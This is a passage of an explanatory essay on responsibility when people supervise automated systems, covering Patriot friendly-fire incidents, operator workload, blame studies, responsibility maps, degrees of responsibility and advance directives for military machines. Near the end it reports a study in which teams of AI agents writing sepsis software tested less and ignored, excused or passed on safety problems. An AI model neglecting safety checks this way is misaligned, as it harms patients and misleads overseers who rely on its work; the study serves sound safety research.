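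### When experts trust the machine

Professionals also rely too much on automated advice. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%. A rule that holds doctors responsible for their decisions doesn't remove this effect, although it may encourage them to check more carefully.

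Crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system had much less time to check. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight towards them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, but got no response. The crew fired and hit a British Tornado, killing both men aboard. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the crew had followed their rules for self-defence.

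Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, though FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it appeared to the aircrew to be working normally. The Patriot battery lacked voice and data links to its headquarters. According to the UK Ministry of Defence summary, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

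Commanders then kept launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before a missile was fired, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot for decades and had warned in the 1990s against relying on its automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

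An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight bias and that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. He is defending a view he had held for years, but other evidence supports much of it. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

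Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the problem back further. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected, but crews' training and procedures didn't tell them this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and train them through routine drills. Its own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

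The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot did its main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, almost certainly with success. However, its largely automatic procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks, and in Iraq it operated among about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control. More control would help only if operators also had better training and information, because a crew that has learned to trust the machine is unlikely to overrule it.

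### Eight tractors at once

Supervising several machines creates a further problem, because a competent and attentive person may be busy with the wrong one. The roboticists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can manage:

Fan-out = (time a robot can work alone + time it then needs from the operator) ÷ time it then needs from the operator

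Suppose each tractor at the container port can work alone for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of the operator's time. The formula gives 60 ÷ 3, or 20 tractors. If she has only eight and one sends an urgent alert at a random moment, there is a 35% chance that she is busy, because the other seven take up 21 minutes of every hour. With 20 tractors, the chance would be 95%.

Fan-out, the number of machines one operator can manage at once, is useful for planning routine work, but a company shouldn't use it to justify relying on an operator in emergencies. An operator can leave a tractor with a flat battery for three minutes, but has to respond sooner if a man is crouching in front of one.

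### Whom do people blame?

When a person and a machine both make mistakes, the public may blame the person too much. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers, each either human or automated, shared control. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. If a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

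However, in two studies by Matija Franklin and colleagues, published in 2021, participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes in difficult situations. The results are compatible because those studies compared a car that drives itself with a person who drives alone. Blame may shift towards the person mainly when someone in the car was supposed to intervene, as in Tempe.

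Participants in such experiments read short stories rather than hearing days of evidence, so the results are only a rough guide to what a jury would do. But the results suggest that a company could reduce how much people blame its product by keeping a person in the driving seat, even if that person can do little to prevent a crash.

### A scapegoat or a fair role?

Critics of naming a human overseer worry that it makes the person a moral crumple zone and lets companies neglect their own responsibilities. Uber's design supports this concern, because its engineers held back the car's emergency braking, assuming Vasquez would intervene. A video of an operator looking at a phone is also much easier to understand than a year of decisions about staffing and software. Porter and colleagues warn that singling out the frontline operator can hide others who deserve as much blame or more.

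The reply is that leaving the role vague doesn't protect anyone. The Army had never properly defined how Patriot crews should supervise the automation, yet its board still recommended a reprimand. If an operator has enough time, training and authority, a clear duty can protect her because she can show that she did what it required, or that her employer made it impossible. This is persuasive only if somebody checks that the duty is achievable, and if the company keeps its own duties.

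Porter and colleagues' four criteria for a fair role provide a way to check.

| Criterion | Safety driver in Tempe | Patriot crews in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Is the role clear? | Yes: watch the road, keep hands and feet ready, and take over in an emergency | Partly: the self-defence rules were clear, but the job of supervising the automation was not |
| Does it suit the context? | Poorly: it relied on one person's constant attention during a monotonous task | No: the procedures suited heavy missile attacks, not skies full of friendly aircraft |
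| Can the person do it with the support available? | Probably that night, but not reliably on every shift | Hardly in the Tornado case; possibly in the F/A-18 case |
| Is it free of conflicts? | Mostly: she also had to record events on a tablet, but wasn't doing so before the crash | No: firing quickly to protect the battery conflicted with checking for friendly aircraft |

Vasquez's role was badly designed, but she could have put her phone away, so it was fair to hold her partly responsible, though much less fair that nobody else faced charges. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a stronger excuse, because they followed their rules and training and had no sign that the aircraft was friendly. Most of the blame for the crew's role belongs to the people who designed it and knew that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. The tactical director's case is harder. He may have had time to abort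 the missile, but his order shows that he didn't understand what the system would do.

The port operator's role fails the third criterion and probably the fourth, since dealing with a fault on one tractor conflicted with watching the others. By itself, a written duty to watch all eight would only make her easier to blame. It would protect her if it also gave her the authority to halt the other tractors while she dealt with a fault, and if the port couldn't punish her for the delay.

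## What further guidance could regulators issue?

Before the tractor hit anybody, the port company could have discovered that its operator's job was unrealistic, but few regulators would have made it check. Researchers have proposed several remedies. A company could map who is responsible for what, and an investigator could calculate how critical each failure was. A commander could authorise a machine's actions in advance. Regulators could test people and machines together as a team, and require one member to lead on safety. No regulator yet requires any of these in general, although existing rules include parts of them.

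### Mapping who does what

Ryan and colleagues propose that a company put a map of responsibilities in its safety case. The map has symbols for actors, for what they do or fail to do, and for resources such as a dataset or an on-screen warning. Lines between the symbols show who is responsible for what and in which sense, who uses a resource, who is subordinate to whom, and who acts in somebody else's place. An asterisk marks anything a machine does or omits, so that the reader knows to keep looking for the person or company responsible for it.

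A group of specialists in the technology, the work and the law makes the map in two stages. They first list the people, organisations and machines involved in daily operation, work backwards to those who developed the system, and draw the connections between them. They then go through every task with a list of prompts. Safety engineers have long used similar prompts to look for technical faults, such as asking what would happen if a plant added too much of a chemical. Gordon Baxter and Ian Sommerville applied the idea to duties, looking for any that were unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. Ryan and colleagues adapted their list and added prompts such as "overloaded" and "late".

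At the container port, the prompts might have raised these questions:

| Prompt | Question |
|---|---|
| Unassigned | Who checks that the software recognises people who are crouching? |
| Duplicated | If a yard supervisor can also stop a tractor, will the supervisor and the operator each wait for the other? |
| Not communicated | Has the manufacturer told the port that most of its training pictures show people standing up? |
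| Overloaded | Can the operator deal with a fault on one tractor and still watch the other seven? |
| Late | What happens if an alert arrives two seconds before impact? |

Ryan and colleagues tried the method on a tool they were developing for doctors who treat type 2 diabetes. The tool predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, or of an event such as a heart attack, over the next six months. The review showed that somebody needed to check the quality of the training data and of the software tools behind the product, so the group gave the developer those jobs. It dealt with several other risks by asking the doctor to discuss the prediction with the patient, study the software's explanation and rely on clinical expertise. The group then noticed that these tasks could lengthen consultations and leave the doctor carrying more risk than before. The map showed where the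 extra risk came from but didn't solve the problem.

Porter and colleagues mention a more drastic remedy from other researchers, who want hospitals to use only AI that presents information, without recommendations, until lawmakers reform product liability. This would protect doctors from blame for bad advice, but patients would lose the benefit of good advice.

### A collision at sea

Porter and colleagues demonstrate the map with a fictitious accident. An operator ashore is controlling a cargo ship with nobody aboard. The operator sees that it will collide with a crewed ship, but loses the connection before they can change course. The cargo ship then switches to autonomous mode. It is raining heavily, and salt has built up on the ship's cameras because of poor maintenance. Engineers trained the collision-avoidance software to cope with one poor source of data, but not with one this poor,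 and it can't classify the other ship in time.

The crew of the other ship expect the cargo ship to follow the international collision rules. Their tracking equipment shows its position, course and speed, but not what it will do next. By the time they realise it won't turn, they can't get out of the way. Several of them die in the collision.

Porter and colleagues begin by mapping the causes, including the lost connection, the missing control signal, the dirty cameras, the software failure and the manufacturer's earlier decision that the software was safe to install. They don't rank these causes, so an investigator is less tempted to stop at the last thing that went wrong.

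They then consider roles, assuming that the communications provider, the operator, the owner, the ship's manufacturer, the sensor manufacturer and the software company all had legal duties to prevent these failures, while the software had only tasks. The ship manufacturer's duty raises a difficult question, because the manufacturer must make the ship as safe as possible but can't train the software for every combination of weather, waves and viewing angle. Unless a regulator specifies how much uncertainty is acceptable, the manufacturer can't know when it has done enough.

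For liability, a lawyer would look for breaches of those duties:

| Company | Possible breach |
|---|---|
| Communications provider | Did it maintain the service and supply suitable hardware? |
| Ship's owner | Did it have the cameras inspected and maintained? |
| Ship's manufacturer | Did it install the cameras correctly and explain how to look after them? |
| Sensor manufacturer | Did it allow for regular exposure to salt water? |
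| Software company | Did it prepare the software for foreseeable conditions at sea? |

The families might prefer to sue over the cameras, because it is much easier to prove that a lens was neglected than to prove what caused a classification error. Porter and colleagues suppose that a claim against the ship's manufacturer succeeds. Prosecutors could also consider manslaughter by gross negligence, corporate manslaughter or offences under British shipping law. They wouldn't need to prove intent for a breach of the collision rules, but the owner would have a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions.

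The operator isn't morally responsible for the missing control signal, because there was no connection to send it through, but they might have been able to warn the other ship. The owner could have had the cameras cleaned, and could probably have foreseen the danger of leaving them dirty. The manufacturer's moral responsibility depends on whether it could have foreseen that the software's limits might lead to someone's death.

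Porter and colleagues added the possible warning after the first version of the map, only when they asked what else the operator could have done. This is a good reason to make the map before an accident. A reviewer with the prompt "unassigned" could have asked who warns nearby ships when the connection fails, and the company could have given somebody that job at almost no cost.

Ryan and colleagues concede that nobody could document and link every decision that affects safety, because too many engineers, suppliers, managers and investors are involved. Porter and colleagues leave lawmakers, regulators and certification bodies out of their diagrams and assume that one manufacturer produced the whole ship. Any map therefore covers only the relationships that somebody considered important.

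The strongest objection is that the company will usually draw up the map itself and may later use it in court to show that it was careful. It has an incentive to describe the operator's duties in detail and its own vaguely. The Nimrod's safety case showed how easily such documents become a paperwork exercise. The evidence for maps is also thin, since Ryan and colleagues tested theirs on the Tempe crash, whose causes they already knew, and on their own diabetes tool. A regulator could reduce the company's bias by having operators review the map and by checking whether each person on it could do the job assigned to them.

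### Putting a number on responsibility

An unranked list of causes may not satisfy an investigator who wants to know which failures mattered most. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility:

Degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the actor's conduct became decisive. An actor who wasn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote could decide the result, so each supporter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so each supporter scores 1.

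Suppose a tractor hits a man because the detector misses him and the operator doesn't press stop. Either safeguard would have saved him if it had worked, so each failure is decisive without any other change. That means k is 0 and each failure scores 1.

Now suppose that the tractor can stop only if the detector sees the man and triggers the brakes, and the brakes work, but both the detector and the brakes fail. Fixing only one of them wouldn't have saved him, so one other change is needed before either failure becomes decisive. That makes k equal to 1, and each failure scores 1/2.

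These scores add up to 2 in the first case, so they are not shares of responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they don't behave like probabilities either. By the same reasoning as in the second case, if a badly run port had ten faults, each of which would have caused the collision by itself, every fault would score only 1/10. The port's managers shouldn't get a lower score for having more faults. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and it would be less misleading.

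The score would also make a poor verdict because it excludes intentions and alternative actions by design, so sabotage and an honest mistake can score the same. The basic formula also counts changes without considering their size. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses, both get the same score. An analyst could weight the changes, but would have to justify the weights.

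The score also depends on the analyst's model. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her score is 1 if the model allows the possibility that Billy's accurate throw would have missed, and 1/2 if it does not. Two experts could therefore agree on all the facts and still give a court different numbers. A number may not be legally necessary, since American courts can often order one of several wrongdoers to pay full compensation.

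Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility. An actor's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they could have expected, given what they believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court could also calculate blame from what someone should have known, such as a drug's well-documented side effects.

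This measure gives odd results for the official who accepted the risk of the captain's drone. Suppose the official believed that each drone had a 1 in 2,000 chance of attacking a civilian lorry, independently of the others, and that no drone would fly without the official's approval. The official's degree of blame is then 1/2,000 for an attack by one particular drone, but about 0.86 for at least one attack by a fleet of 4,000. Both numbers are correct, so a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each choose the one that suits their case.

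The formula is more useful to designers. If the detector and the operator both act in time to stop a tractor, and either would have been enough, each scores 1/2 for the safe stop. If only the detector could have stopped it, the detector scores 1 and the tractor has no backup. A regulator could require at least two safeguards that would each work alone, and an operator with two seconds to react wouldn't count as one.

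The calculation can be very slow for complicated systems, but Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2020) show in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* that it is manageable for many team plans. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) adds that the scores broadly match how people allocate responsibility. This makes the scores easier to explain, but people's intuitions about blame can be unfair.

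### Authorising a machine's actions in advance

Maps and scores don't help a commander whose machine acts too fast for anyone to follow, or so slowly that everyone stops paying attention. For these cases, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests an advance control directive, in which a commander would authorise beforehand what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive about the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

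The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers and with experts in simulation, decision-making, technology and military operations. They would rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow, for example by slowing down a defence against cyberattacks or speeding up a long undersea surveillance voyage. The commander would then sign the directive. During the mission, the machine would compare its surroundings with the scenarios in the directive, act within the agreed limits, and hand over a record when it regained contact.

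Devitt lists nine kinds of content, which could apply to the captain's drone like this:

| Content | The captain's drone |
|---|---|
| The machine and its weaknesses | It often mistakes civilian lorries for military ones of the same make |
| Suitable conditions | The terrain and weather in which testers found it reliable |
| Authorised missions | Military lorries on 20 kilometres of road, for six hours |
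| Legal and other rules | The duty to take precautions, and the rules of engagement |
| The commander's goals and attitude to risk | Whether to let a doubtful target go |
| Who is responsible for what | The manufacturer for the functions it designed, the captain for the actions she authorised |
| Safety procedures | When the drone must break off the mission |
| Damaged machines | Who recovers the drone if it crashes |
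| Records | What the drone detected and did |

In medicine, a directive has less force if the patient didn't understand the choices. Devitt applies the same principle to commanders. If the army had hidden the test report from the captain, it couldn't fairly hold her responsible for accepting the drone's weakness. If the report was in the directive she signed, she could hardly claim she didn't know about it. A more senior commander could rely on a summary but would still accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the drone.

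Much of the content for a directive may already exist. In 2019 Australia described its controls on autonomous weapons at every stage from design to the decision to use one, including a record of decisions that auditors can check. A directive would bring this material together in one document, signed by one person.

Devitt acknowledges a serious weakness in the analogy. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but a lot of evidence suggests they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly and patients can't discuss every possibility beforehand, and war is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that commanders can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine won't revise the agreement later.

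This answer is only partly convincing, because the machine still has to recognise which situation it is in. Devitt describes a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool it. A drone that mistakes one lorry for another could follow its directive and still kill the evacuees. A directive written the week before also couldn't have mentioned the relief agency's message, which arrived on the morning of the attack. Any rule on these directives should therefore require an expiry date and a fresh check immediately before launch.

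Devitt argues that actions in war must be linked to particular people, whereas a company can be held responsible for a self-driving car. It would be unreasonable to ask the nurse to write a directive before her drive home, but directives could work for civil professionals who send machines out of contact, such as a rescue team that sends a robot into a collapsed mine. The new shipping code already contains a simple version of this, since the master must approve a voyage plan before the navigation system uses it.

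### Testing the team as a whole

Most regulators approve the machine and license the person separately. A detector and an operator might each pass their own tests but together miss a crouching man. A regulator could instead require a port to test one operator with eight tractors, including sessions in which one tractor has a fault while another is about to hit a dummy. EASA comes closest to this in its guidance, where it asks companies to involve representative users in realistic scenarios.

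The test results would apply only to similar teams. Hughes and Habli recommend that researchers report what kind of team they studied, and a test certificate could use the same categories. These include who leads, how members communicate, whether they are in the same place, and how long the team will exist. If the port later gave the operator ten tractors or moved her control room to another city, it might need to repeat the test.

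The main objection is cost, because a company that sells scanning software to 200 hospitals can't test it with every radiology department. The supplier could test a few typical teams, and each hospital could check how its own team differs. England's two clinical safety standards already divide the work between supplier and hospital in roughly this way.

### Should one member lead on safety?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that testing team members separately can mislead. The study compared single AI agents with teams of agents that all ran on the same model. It used five of Anthropic's Claude models. In most tests, a team had one agent as project manager and eight as programmers, and researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times.

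One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating even the minimum number of patients would have cost more than $1,400 on average, so the agents had to choose between the safety requirement and the cost limit.

| Model | Change in the share of sepsis cases caught when a team replaced a single agent |
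|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |

Better models did not always make worse teams. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview, the most capable of these models, had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of between 12 and 17. A test of one agent, or of a team on one task, was a poor guide to what a team would do elsewhere.

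Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams safer. A group chat and several kinds of review didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't work either, nor did having programmers report concerns to the manager. The most reliable solution combined a written statement of the system's safety requirements with a safety lead, a programmer who could change anybody's work and had to make sure the finished system was safe. Even this only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task.

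The explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often and were more likely to ignore a problem, excuse it or leave it to another agent. In the sepsis task, single agents caught on average 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the system, found a problem and tried to fix it reduced the difference to about 4 points. These behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

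This evidence applies most directly to companies that use teams of AI agents to write safety-critical software, perhaps including the next version of the tractor's detector. A regulator could reasonably ask such a company which agent checks the whole system and which person checks that agent, though the company would remain responsible.

The findings of Srinivasan and colleagues apply less well to teams that include people. They didn't study any people, or any models from other companies, and they gave the agents goals that no team could meet. They also judged the teams against a single agent, which may not be safe enough itself. Psychologists have known since bystander experiments in the 1960s that people show diffusion of responsibility. But people also get tired, fear their managers and worry about blame, so a safety lead who works well among AI agents might keep quiet among people.

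The lead in the experiments also had real power, so a port that copied the idea should give the role to somebody who can stop the tractors without losing a bonus. In another test, where agents wrote consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised one model's ethics scores above those of a single agent. This is weak evidence for making the lead independent.

### Which proposals suit both civil and military use?

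Responsibility maps are the best candidate for a rule covering both civil and military systems, because civil regulators and defence ministries already use safety cases. A ministry could keep a weapon's technical weaknesses secret and still publish which post was responsible for each check. Testing whole teams also suits both sectors, although an army would have to repeat its tests more often because its enemies adapt.

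Safety leads could also work in both civil and military settings. Hospitals in England already have clinical safety officers and British forces have duty holders, but they may not be present when a team makes a decision. A commander in battle may need to overrule a safety lead, but should have to record the reason. Advance control directives mainly suit armed forces and the few civil professionals whose machines work out of contact. Degrees of responsibility can help designers and investigators in any setting, but regulators should not use them to decide who pays or goes to prison.

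Armed forces could also borrow two ideas from British road law. A duty of candour would oblige the people who manage the drone to tell safety investigators about its known weaknesses. The ministry could also pay the evacuees' families first, as motor insurers will do for automated vehicles, and argue later about whether the captain, the colonel or the manufacturer was to blame.
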